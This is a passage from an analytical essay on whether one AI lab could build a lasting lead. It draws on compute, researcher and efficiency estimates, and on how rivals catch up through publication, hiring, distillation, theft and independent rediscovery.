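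Hanson suggested using citations to measure how uneven AI advances are in size, since more important papers generally get more citations. Other researchers had divided each paper's citation count by the average for its field and year, and found nearly the same pattern in most fields, with most papers getting few citations and a small number getting very many. Hanson argued that if AI advances were unusually uneven in size, citations to AI papers should be unusually uneven too. He expected that they wouldn't be, but he didn't analyse the AI data.

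He repeated the argument in *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a 2019 interview with AI Impacts. He said that citations seemed to be equally uneven in every field, and that even the most cited papers received a fairly small fraction of the total. He accepted that AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, was a large single advance, but said it didn't look out of line with seventy years of progress in computing.

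Gundlach and colleagues' results are hard to fit with this picture. If one change in design accounts for 72% of the measured gains, progress in that part of AI has been very lumpy. Citations may be a poor measure of how much an advance is worth. One possible reason, which Hanson himself raised, is that researchers cite papers according to their rank within a field. Every field would then show the same citation pattern, however much more valuable its best ideas are than the rest. He thought this unlikely but offered no evidence against it.

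A reader of Hanson's post made a different objection, that small ideas can also add up to a sudden jump. None of the many improvements that went into the first atomic bomb would have produced a nuclear explosion without the others.

Hanson's view still has some support in the data. He argued that big ideas usually need many smaller ones to make them work, and this seems true of the Transformer. Its advantage over the LSTM was modest in small training runs and grew over several years as many companies trained larger models. Developers also needed other inventions to make those larger runs possible. Gundlach and colleagues point out that some changes save little compute but make training more stable, let it finish sooner, or spread the work across many chips. These changes account for little or none of the progress in their percentages.

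### Why the largest ideas didn't give one company a lasting lead

Google and DeepMind, both owned by Alphabet, found the two ideas behind 88% of the gains in Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction. Google's researchers described the Transformer in *Attention Is All You Need* in June 2017, and DeepMind published the Chinchilla result in March 2022. Rivals could learn both ideas by reading the papers. OpenAI released GPT, its first language model with the Transformer design, a year after Google's paper.

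Alphabet shared almost all of its most valuable findings, which explains how a few ideas and a few companies can account for so much progress without any of those companies getting far ahead.

The companies with the most compute still gained the most from both ideas, whoever had discovered them, because the ideas save more in larger training runs. A university group that read the same papers as OpenAI couldn't train a model large enough to get a several-hundredfold gain.

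Ho and colleagues estimated that the Transformer was worth nearly two years of average progress in algorithms. If Google had kept the design secret, it might have had a lead of about that length in training efficiency, or a shorter one if another lab had soon come up with the same idea. Google would also have had to recognise how valuable the design was, when much of the eventual benefit hadn't yet appeared in the small models of 2017.

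The record of published ideas is therefore a poor guide to a future in which the leading lab publishes very little. To learn what companies have kept secret, we need evidence from their models' performance.

### Company effects

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, looked for such evidence in 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test that covers many subjects, and fitted this equation:

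log-odds of the score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(training compute) + period effect + company effect + remainder

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio between a model's score and the amount it falls short of 100%. The researchers used them because a model that scores 98% has little room left to improve. Ten times as much compute raises the log-odds by 0.79, which takes a model from 50% to about 69%. The period effect is the gain developers in general made over time. The company effect is how much better or worse a company's models do than expected from their compute and date, and the remainder is specific to each model.

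Dividing any of these effects by 0.79 and raising 10 to the result converts it to a multiple of compute. The period effect for the last months of the data is 0.69, so a developer in early 2023 needed about 7.5 times as much compute as one in late 2024 to get the same score. Spread evenly, this is about 3.5-fold a year, close to the older estimate by Ho and colleagues.

But all of the gain had appeared by the middle period, from October 2023 to June 2024. The lack of further improvement in the last period could be chance, or it could be that progress had moved to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Mertens and colleagues left these models out because they had no data on how much compute such models use while answering.

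The next table converts their company effects into compute, comparing each company with a group of small developers. A factor of 10 means the company got the same score with a tenth of the compute.

| Company | Efficiency compared with small developers | Clearly different from small developers? |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 61 times | Yes |
| Microsoft | 60 times | Yes |
| 01.AI | 23 times | Yes |
| xAI | 13 times | No |
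| OpenAI | 10 times | No |
| Anthropic | 9 times | No |
| Alibaba (Qwen models) | 7 times | Yes |
| Google | 6 times | Yes |
| Meta | 5 times | Borderline |
| DeepSeek | 2 times | No |

Some companies clearly got more from their compute than others. Company effects explained 14% to 34% of the differences in performance, depending on which models the researchers included. But the estimates are very imprecise for the companies most likely to gain a decisive advantage. The 95% range for OpenAI runs from about one-fifth to more than 500 times the efficiency of a small developer, so the data are compatible with OpenAI having either an enormous secret advantage or none.

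The companies at the top of the table may rank there because they used other models to train their small ones. Microsoft trained its small Phi models largely on synthetic text. Nvidia made its Minitron models by cutting down a larger model and training the result on the larger model's outputs. The study counts only the compute for the final small model, so the help from other models looks like very efficient software.

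The ranking also changes with model size. Among the 61 largest models from major companies, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic have the highest company effects. Their estimated effects are within a factor of about three of one another, but these comparisons depend on outside guesses about how much compute the companies used.

### Compute and performance at the frontier

For the best models of each period, Mertens and colleagues found that compute explained 80–90% of the differences in performance. They compared Meta's Llama 2 70B, the top model in the first part of their data, with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the top model in the last part. The log-odds of GPT-4.5's score were 2.5 higher. More compute added 2.9, shared progress added 0.7 and the change of company added 0.3, but GPT-4.5 did worse for its compute than OpenAI's other models, which subtracted 1.3.

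They concluded that a single company or country is unlikely to stay ahead without better access to compute. This is plausible, but the comparison probably exaggerates how much compute contributed. It starts from Llama 2, which wasn't really at the frontier. OpenAI had released GPT-4 several months earlier, and GPT-4 was clearly better and had used about 25 times as much compute. The later growth in compute therefore looks much larger than it was.

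The estimate of GPT-4.5's training compute is also doubtful. OpenAI hasn't published the figure, and the study uses about 4 × 10²⁷ operations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says only that the largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶, about one fortieth of that. If OpenAI used a tenth as much compute as the study assumes, the contribution of compute would fall from 2.9 to 2.1, which would still be most of the improvement. Mertens and colleagues also repeated their analysis without the models whose compute estimates came from the least certain source, and compute remained the most important factor.

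Better software mattered more for small models. In January 2023, the smallest model from a major company that could reach 15% on the test, after a correction for lucky guesses, came from Google. A later Nvidia model scored slightly higher with a fiftieth of the compute. Shared progress and company effects contributed about equally to this reduction. But both models were far behind the best of their time, so the result is better evidence of how little compute a company needs to reproduce an old ability than of who can reach a new one first.

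### Differences within companies

Models from the same company also differed widely in efficiency. After the researchers allowed for compute, period and company, they found that among the major companies' models, one at the 10th percentile of efficiency would have needed 41 times as much compute to match one at the 90th percentile. On a separate test of mathematics, the difference was 186-fold.

Some of this variation comes from specialisation, since a company may train one model for programming and another for general knowledge, and a single test will favour one of them. Some may come from experiments that worked better than others. A company's average efficiency is therefore a poor guide to how its next model will do, and a lab that builds one very efficient model hasn't necessarily found a method that will keep working.

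The variation could also hide the kind of advantage that matters most. The equation gives each company one fixed effect for the whole period of about two and a half years. If a company made a secret breakthrough halfway through, or AI began to speed up its research, much of the benefit would show up in the remainder for its later models. Mertens and colleagues didn't have enough models from each company to measure such changes.

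A company effect on MMLU-Pro can also come from good data, distillation or practice with similar questions. It can show, at most, whether past research findings stayed with the company long enough to affect the products it sold.

The data end in March 2025, so they also miss most of the shift to reasoning models. According to an estimate cited by Epoch AI, early reasoning models improved results on difficult science and mathematics tests about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would have. When Mertens and colleagues added the ten reasoning models they had excluded, compute was still the largest factor at the frontier, but its share fell. Epoch AI also observed in early 2026 that the best models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Software therefore probably explains more of the gap between leading companies now than it did in these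 data.

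## Counts of researchers and computing power inside and outside the leading labs

The boost a lab needs to match everyone else depends on its share of the world's AI research. That share varies widely depending on whether we count people or chips, and on whom we include in the rest of the world.

### People

There is no census of AI researchers, but conference submissions give a rough idea of how many there are. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, received about 21,600 papers for its main programme in 2025 and accepted about 5,300. AAAI, which covers all of AI, received about 29,000 for its January 2026 meeting, from more than 75,000 authors. Many of those authors were students or scientists who use AI in another field, but many active researchers submitted nothing to AAAI that year, and staff at the leading labs publish less than they used to. A worldwide total of 100,000 researchers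 is plausible, though it could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three.

The largest American labs have a few thousand employees each. Anthropic had 5,300 at the end of September 2026, according to its filing to go public (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). The figures for the other labs are from 2025, when Google DeepMind had around 6,000 employees, OpenAI had a little over 3,000 in the middle of the year, and Meta's AI division had just under 3,000 after job cuts in October.

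The Chinese developers with known head counts are much smaller. Z.ai had about 880 employees in mid-2025 and MiniMax had 385 that September, roughly three quarters of them in research and development. DeepSeek credited about 200 people on the paper describing its R1 model.

Anthropic's staff of 5,300 includes people in sales, law and customer support. For the number who work on making AI better, 2,000 seems a reasonable guess, and 5,300 is the upper limit.

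### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Computing power is easier to count than researchers. The research group Epoch AI measures it in H100-equivalents, meaning the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak speed. Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but some had not yet been installed. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million were running if installation takes three months, and about 12 million if it takes six.

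Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google owned about a quarter of the world's total. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little and rent compute from these companies and others, so ownership is a poor guide to who can run experiments.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) therefore estimates how much computing power five American developers used in December 2025, for research and customers combined. The table's last column compares each estimate with the 16 million chips that were probably running.

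| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | 90% range | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

OpenAI probably had the largest share, but the ranges overlap so much that DeepMind may have been ahead. The estimates don't cover Chinese developers because Epoch AI knows the American industry better, but it believes these five had more compute than any other AI developer (*Our estimates of how much computing power is used*, 2026).

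Together the five used less than 40% of the world's AI compute. The rest probably went to smaller language-model companies, people running open-weight models, image and video generation, robotics, biology, and the systems that choose which posts and adverts people see. Most of these uses do nothing to improve frontier AI software.

Google is unusual because DeepMind probably uses slightly under half of its parent company's compute. About half of Google's machine learning compute goes to its cloud business, which serves outside customers as well as companies that use Google's own models. If Google gave DeepMind all of its compute, DeepMind would have a quarter of the world's AI compute and would need only a threefold boost to match the rest of the world. Google would have to abandon its cloud customers and the recommendation systems behind much of its business, so this is more plausible in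 an emergency than in an ordinary year.

### How much goes to research

Labs also use their chips to serve customers. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between research and customers in 2025, after giving research a larger share in 2024. Anthropic seems to favour research more heavily. It spent $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, and *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reported that less than a third of this went to serving customers. OpenAI may therefore have had a smaller lead over Anthropic in research compute than in total compute.

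Research here includes training the models that a company releases, but that accounts for a minority of the spending. Of the roughly $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024, only about $500 million paid for the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found the same pattern at MiniMax and Z.ai, where final runs took about 23% and 12% of that spending. These figures probably overstate experiments' share of the computing, because chips sit idle more often between experiments and after failed jobs than during a long training run.

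The Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai published their spending before selling shares in Hong Kong. MiniMax spent $141 million on research compute in the year to September 2025, and Z.ai spent $216 million in the year to June, not counting the hardware it owns. Together they had about two fifths as many employees as OpenAI in mid-2025, but they spent only 7% as much on research compute as OpenAI did in 2024. Comparing only staff numbers would greatly overstate their strength as rivals.

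The gap in total compute was also large. Epoch AI found that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, and that OpenAI spent even more. Spending has kept rising. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You of Epoch AI put Anthropic's compute bill for the third quarter of 2026 at nearly $10 billion, compared with $433 million for all of 2023.

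### Why a head count misleads

Counting all 100,000 researchers makes the outside world look stronger than it is. Most of their papers have nothing to do with training frontier models, and most of the researchers couldn't test an idea on a large model. Universities have been falling behind companies for years. In research from about 2023, summarised by Eastwood in *Study: Industry now dominates AI research*, Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson found that companies' models were on average 29 times as large as academic ones, and that 96% of the largest models in any given year came from industry. About 70% of people with a doctorate in AI went to work for companies, up from 20% two decades earlier.

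Public money hasn't made up the difference. In 2021, US government agencies other than the Department of Defense allocated $1.5 billion to academic AI research, about as much as Google spent on DeepMind in 2019. OpenAI spent more than three times that amount on research compute in 2024.

But ignoring outsiders would be a mistake too, because they have supplied methods that the large labs use in their best models:

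- In April 2021, researchers at Zhuiyi Technology, a small company in Shenzhen, published rotary position embedding, a way for a Transformer to keep track of how far apart two words are. Google used it in PaLM in 2022 and Meta used it in Llama in 2023.
- In May 2022, a group based mainly at Stanford University published FlashAttention, which speeds up a Transformer by reducing how often the chip has to move data in and out of its main memory. By March 2023 it was part of PyTorch, the free software that many AI labs use to build models.
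- In late 2024, Keller Jordan and several collaborators released Muon, a faster way of adjusting a model's parameters during training. They developed it on models small enough for amateurs to train. In July 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot AI used a version of it to train Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters.

Muon also shows that outsiders can't easily test a method at large scale. Moonshot found that training became unstable at larger sizes and had to add a fix. A group without thousands of chips would have struggled to discover the problem. OpenAI hired Jordan.

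All three methods were public, so a leading lab could use them as freely as its rivals. Open research like this adds to the world's progress but does little to stop a leader from increasing its lead.

A head count also treats every researcher as equally productive and leaves out the AI agents that now do part of the work inside the labs.

### One lab's share

The table uses Anthropic as the example because its filing gives a recent head count. Suppose that 2,000 of its employees do research, and that all the frontier developers in America and China have a total of 12,000 researchers. The table combines these guesses with the rough world total of 100,000 researchers and Epoch AI's central estimates for compute in December 2025. The required boost is everyone else's total divided by Anthropic's.

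| Compared with | Anthropic's share | Required boost |
|---|---|---|
| All AI researchers | 2% | 49 times |
| Researchers at frontier developers | 17% | 5 times |
| All AI compute in operation | 7% | 12 times |
| Compute used by the five American labs | 19% | 4 times |

The same company would need a boost of anywhere from 4-fold to 49-fold, depending on the comparison, and the researcher counts behind some of these figures are guesses. The 49-fold boost needed to match the rest of the world's researchers rises to 149-fold if the world has 300,000 AI researchers. The 5-fold boost needed to match researchers at the other frontier developers falls to 3-fold if frontier developers have only 8,000 researchers, and rises to 9-fold if they have 20,000. OpenAI, which has more chips, would need an 8-fold boost to match the rest of the world's compute and a 2.5-fold boost to match that of the other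 four labs.

People and chips both contribute to research, so neither count is enough alone. If they matter equally, so that doubling either one multiplies research output by about 1.4, Anthropic would need a boost of about 25 times to match the whole world, or four to five times to match the other frontier developers.

A comparison limited to compute used for AI research would be better than one using the world total or the five labs' total, but nobody has measured that. The world total is too large because most of those chips do no AI research, and the five labs' total is too small because it leaves out China and the universities. If, for illustration, each of the five labs used half of its compute for research and everybody else used a tenth, Anthropic would have 15% of the world's research compute and need a boost of about six times. If everybody else used three tenths, Anthropic would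 have 10% and need a boost of about nine times. OpenAI would need just under four times in the first case and about six in the second.

The largest labs would therefore probably need a boost of between fourfold and ninefold. That is much less than the head count of all researchers suggests, but still large compared with the differences between today's public models. By Cunningham and colleagues' rough figures, even a fourfold boost would require a lead of 16 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, eight times the gap between OpenAI and Anthropic in September 2026.

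Duplicated work among the rivals would lower the requirement, while a shortage of chips for experiments would make any given boost harder to reach.

### How quickly the shares can change

World AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, so the totals for December 2025 are already far out of date. Shares of the total change more slowly, but those of the leading labs have been growing. OpenAI quadrupled its computing power in 2024 and again in 2025, while the world total roughly tripled in 2025.

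In May 2026, Epoch AI calculated what would happen if this continued. If OpenAI and Anthropic together started with 20% of the world's compute and quadrupled it every year while the total tripled, they would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. If the two companies split that compute equally, each would need a fourfold boost after two and a half years and a 1.5-fold boost after five.

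Epoch AI offered this as a naive illustration and cautioned that once the leading labs use most of the world's AI chips, their computing power can grow only as fast as the industry makes more chips. Spending on AI chips and data centres was already approaching $1 trillion a year, and it would have to more than double every year to quadruple the supply annually.

A lab can also take compute from a competitor. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. If nothing else had changed since December 2025, moving Colossus 1 from xAI to Anthropic would have cut the boost Anthropic needed to match the other four labs from about 4.1 to 3.1. Making Anthropic's researchers a third more productive would have improved its relative position by the same amount.

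Commercial success makes such deals easier. Anthropic took in $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and spent $5.6 billion on compute (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*). Its filing lists infrastructure contracts worth $630 billion with suppliers including Microsoft, Amazon and SpaceX. Anthropic is committed to about 70% of that amount even if its sales fall short.

But the chips mostly belong to other companies, some of which are also competitors. Google rents computing power to Anthropic, while its own lab, DeepMind, builds rival models. Nolan noted that nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through cloud marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If one of these companies thought Anthropic was about to pull far ahead of everyone else, it could choose not to renew Anthropic's chip contracts when they ran out, and use the chips for its own research.

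## Measurements of how fast rivals catch up

Even a lab with most of the world's chips would lose its lead if rivals could copy its results within weeks. Evaluators usually measure how fast rivals catch up by finding when a leading company first released a model that scored as high as a follower's new model. The time between the two releases is the follower's lag.

Because this method relies on release dates, it leaves out any time the leader had a model before releasing it. It is also slow to register a sudden leap. If one company released a far better model tomorrow, its rivals' measured lag would grow only as months passed without them matching it.

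### The leading American companies

The top American labs have been overtaking one another every few weeks or months. The table shows who led the Epoch Capabilities Index from August 2025 to March 2026, using scores Epoch AI published in May 2026.

| Leading model | Score | Rival model that matched it | Score | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 7) | 150.0 | Google's Gemini 3 Pro (November 18) | 153.5 | 15 weeks |
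| Gemini 3 Pro (November 18) | 153.5 | OpenAI's GPT-5.2 (December 11) | 153.7 | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5.2 (December 11) | 153.7 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (February 5) | 155.3 | 8 weeks |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex (February 5) | 155.9 | Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 19) | 156.6 | 2 weeks |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 19) | 156.6 | OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro (March 5) | 157.7 | 2 weeks |

Each score has an uncertainty range of about ten points, so any single delay in the table could be wrong by months. But the scores suggest that no company was clearly ahead for long. Companies outside the top three weren't far behind either. xAI's Grok 4 matched OpenAI's o3 twelve weeks after o3's release, and Meta's Muse Spark came within 0.2 points of Claude Opus 4.6 after nine weeks. Amodei likewise described the American frontier companies as "rarely more than a few months apart", as quoted by Lotz (2026) in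 *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

These leads are far shorter than the 19 months that a lab with a tenth of the world's research input would need if software efficiency doubled every six months. If efficiency doubled every month, the lab would need a lead of just over three months, which is about how long OpenAI's lead with GPT-5 lasted.

Google's recent history shows how quickly a lead can disappear. It had the best public model in late February 2026, according to Epoch AI's scores. In mid-August, TechCentral's *Inside Google's frantic push to close the AI gap* (2026) described the company as trying to catch up after Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's latest updates. Google had fallen behind even though it owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute. It was back among the leaders by December with its next generation of models, Gemini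 4.

### Open-weight and Chinese models

An open-weight model sets a minimum level for everyone else's research, because anyone with enough chips can download it and build on it. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were three months, or about seven points on its index, behind the best closed ones. In May 2026 it estimated that the gap had averaged four months, or eight points, since January. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that each point makes researchers 9% more productive. At that rate, an eight-point lead would make a lab's researchers about twice as productive, much less than the fourfold to ninefold boost that the largest labs would probably need.

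Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so the open-weight lag and the Chinese lag are hard to separate. Including closed Chinese models doesn't seem to shorten the lag. In Epoch AI's May dataset, Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6, higher than Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Max at 150.2.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), found a longer lag. It tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model from April 2026, and concluded that the model was about eight months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek's own results put it only about two months behind.

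CAISI treats AI models like students who sit the same exam. Each model has an ability and each task has a difficulty, and

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

CAISI then finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit the results, and converts the abilities to a scale on which each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

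### How the choice of test changes the lag

Other evaluators have found lags that fall between those two figures. The table includes results from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, and *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a web page that uses a combined index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis.

| Test | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own selection of tests (CAISI) | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2 months |
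| Artificial Analysis index (*How far behind is open-source AI?*) | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2.2 months |
| Artificial Analysis index (*How far behind is open-source AI?*) | GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months |
| Epoch Capabilities Index (Epoch AI) | Average, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Short cybersecurity tasks (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| Long simulated cyberattacks (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | 7 months |
| Cybersecurity index, October 2026 (Epoch AI) | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
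| Reasoning about furniture assembly, September 2026 (Epoch AI) | Best open-weight models | 7 months |
| Tests in five fields (CAISI) | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months |

DeepSeek's model came close to GPT-5.5 on well-known public tests, scoring 90% against 96% on difficult science questions and 97% against 100% on a mathematics competition. It trailed by much more on a private test, built by CAISI, of rewriting programs in another programming language (44% against 78%) and on a partly private set of abstract puzzles (46% against 79%).

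Developers can train their models on public test questions, deliberately or by accident, but can't easily do so with private ones. One analysis of 17 benchmarks found that open-weight models were 8–10 months behind on private tests and 4–6 months behind on public ones. The newsletter Interconnects AI suggests that the leading Chinese labs focus slightly more on benchmarks than the American labs do, in order to appear just behind the frontier, though it also calls their models strong.

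Private tests can exaggerate the lag too. To keep their questions secret, some evaluators run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, whose software may have faults that lower the scores. CAISI avoided this by running DeepSeek's model itself on cloud chips and checking that it could reproduce one of the company's own results. CAISI's overall result also depends on how it weights the five fields. It weights them equally, so the abstract puzzles and a single cybersecurity test, two of the model's weakest areas, count for two fifths of DeepSeek's result.

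The longer lags are probably more relevant to a lead in AI research, because research involves unfamiliar problems and long projects. These are more like rewriting a program or working through a simulated attack than answering exam questions.

An average lag can also hide tasks the follower can't do at all. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports tests that July of Moonshot's Kimi K3 on 41 security flaws in the software that runs programs inside the Chrome browser. The best American models took full control in 20 of the 41 cases on average, but Kimi K3 never did. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2, which was released only about a month earlier.

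Evaluators disagree on whether followers are catching up faster than they used to. AISI's estimate of the lag in cybersecurity fell from 6–10 months for earlier open-weight models to 4–7 months for GLM-5.2. On the Artificial Analysis index, the lag peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 and has since fallen to 2–3.5 months. The analysis of 17 benchmarks found instead that the gap was smallest in January 2025 and has grown slowly since then. Tang Jie, the chief executive of the Chinese developer Z.ai, has also said that the gap may be widening.

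### OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1

Reasoning models are a good example of how a breakthrough spreads, because the dates are clear. OpenAI released the first one, o1-preview, on September 12, 2024. DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model, on January 20, 2025, a little over four months after o1-preview and less than seven weeks after the full version of o1. Neither figure includes the time OpenAI had the method before showing it to anyone.

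DeepSeek also needed less compute. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ operations and speculates that o1 took about ten times as many. Several other labs released reasoning models within months. So the largest improvement in AI software in several years gave OpenAI a lead of only a few months on standard tests.

R1 was less of a match for OpenAI's models in practical use. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) argues that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas the open-weight models of mid-2026 can do many of the coding tasks that earn Anthropic its money. The paper describes a cycle in which one lab pulls ahead with an advance, then the others work out what it did and catch up. By the paper's measure, open-weight models caught up in half the time of the previous cycle in each new one. But there have been only three cycles, and the researchers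 chose different tests for each.

### Publication

The easiest way for followers to catch up is to read how the leader did it. DeepSeek published its method for R1 along with the model, and several other Chinese labs then released open-weight models. Baidu had been committed to closed models, and it cited DeepSeek when it changed that policy.

The leading American companies now publish much less about how they build their models. Epoch AI's May dataset includes an estimate of training compute for Kimi K2.5 but none for GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7. Meta, which used to release the parameters of its Llama models, initially offered Muse Spark only as a service. OpenAI still publishes some information about its progress. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) argues that the public needs to understand how the company's most capable systems drive research inside the lab. Rivals can learn from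 that kind of report that they are falling behind without learning how to catch up.

The leaders benefit from keeping their methods secret while followers publish theirs. OpenAI and Anthropic can read DeepSeek's papers, including its methods for reducing the memory a model needs and for training it to reason, while DeepSeek learns little from theirs. In the simple model of leaks in both directions, this imbalance can let a lab pull ahead with fewer than half of all findings.

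### Staff who change jobs

Researchers take what they know with them when they move. Some have left OpenAI for smaller companies such as Mistral AI in France. The Chinese news outlet that published Liu (2026), *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, reported that Jeff Dean left Google in August 2026, after almost 27 years there, along with several senior colleagues to start a company.

Nobody has measured how many months of lead a company loses when researchers leave for rivals, but the leading companies probably gain more from hiring than they lose from departures. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about $350,000 a year, roughly twice what DeepSeek pays after adjusting for the cost of living. It also notes that the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Academics also mostly move to companies with more compute.

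A researcher's knowledge also goes out of date. Someone who leaves OpenAI today can tell a new employer which methods worked last month, but not which will work next month. If AI speeds up research, that knowledge will lose its value sooner. And if AI agents do most of the experiments, each employee may know less of what the lab has learned.

### Distillation

Distillation lets a rival train its own model on another model's answers without knowing how that model was built. DeepSeek used answers from its own R1 model to train smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family. The table gives the results Epoch AI compiled.

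| Model | Parameters in use at once | Competition mathematics (AIME) | Difficult science questions (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, large | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, medium | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, small | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

Distillation doesn't require much data. About 4 billion tokens, or pieces of text, are enough to distil R1, and the Chinese company MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation can reduce the compute a follower needs several times over, but probably not tenfold, which is roughly the compute gap between many followers and the leaders. A threefold saving would be worth about six months of software progress at Ho's best guess of a tenfold gain each year. That is longer than the average open-weight lag on Epoch AI's index,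 so distillation could be a large part of why followers stay close.

Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling from Claude's outputs. Epoch AI considers distillation the most convincing explanation of how labs with little compute could keep up, but notes that a model trained on another's answers often does well on a few tests and worse elsewhere, particularly where it has to recall a lot of facts. To reason well in many situations, the model also needs to learn from its own trial and error, so a lab that distills still has to build practice tasks and pay for that training. Distillation can do much more for particular abilities such as mathematics, where distilling R1 saved some of the Qwen models more than a hundredfold in compute.

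Distillation can't start until the rival has access to the leader's model. A lab can largely prevent it by keeping its best model for its own staff or selling access only to customers it trusts.

### Theft

A rival that stole a model's parameters could match the leader as soon as it had the files and enough chips to run them. The closest public example is the leak of Meta's first LLaMA model in early March 2023, when somebody posted its parameters online about a week after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers. LLaMA wasn't the best model of its time, and Meta had already given copies to many people, so the leak is a poor guide to how well OpenAI or Anthropic can protect a model that never leaves their own servers. A successful thief would have good reason to keep quiet, so the lack of known thefts is only weak evidence of good security.

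The labs take the risk seriously. Anthropic has delayed training its next model, partly to protect its parameters better, although Amodei said there had been no security incident. OpenAI tightened its internal security after early tests of Astra's hacking abilities, according to Fortune (2026).

AI is also making break-ins cheaper. Epoch AI found that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 could turn published fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the update, for about $1,000 per attack. A leading lab may still be breached despite having better AI for its defence, because an attacker needs to find only one way in.

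### Independent rediscovery

A rival may also find the leader's method independently, as academics did with cryptographic methods that GCHQ and IBM had kept secret. In AI this is hard to distinguish from copying, because the leader's product usually reveals something about the method. OpenAI hid most of o1's reasoning from users, but anyone could see that the model thought for longer and got better answers. OpenAI also announced that it had used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. But in early 2024, months before o1 came out, DeepSeek had already published the reinforcement learning method it later used for R1.

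Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which several runners managed soon after Roger Bannister showed it was possible. Once one lab has succeeded, others know the effort is worthwhile. Similarly, Soviet physicists found a working reactor design almost as soon as they learned that the Americans had one.

A lab that has only a hint still has to find out which version of the idea works. Then it has to do a new training run, which may take three months, while the leader keeps advancing. MiniMax and Z.ai spend much more on experiments and other research than on final training runs, so they evidently can't just copy finished recipes.

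A leader that released nothing would give no such hints, so the months DeepSeek took to follow o1 are a poor guide to how long it would take to match a model that nobody outside OpenAI had seen.

### Models that labs use before releasing them

Labs have often had models for months before releasing them. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months because it was unsure about the model's safety. OpenAI showed results from o3 in December 2024 but didn't release it until April 2025. xAI matched o3 twelve weeks after that release, which was almost seven months after OpenAI first showed the results.

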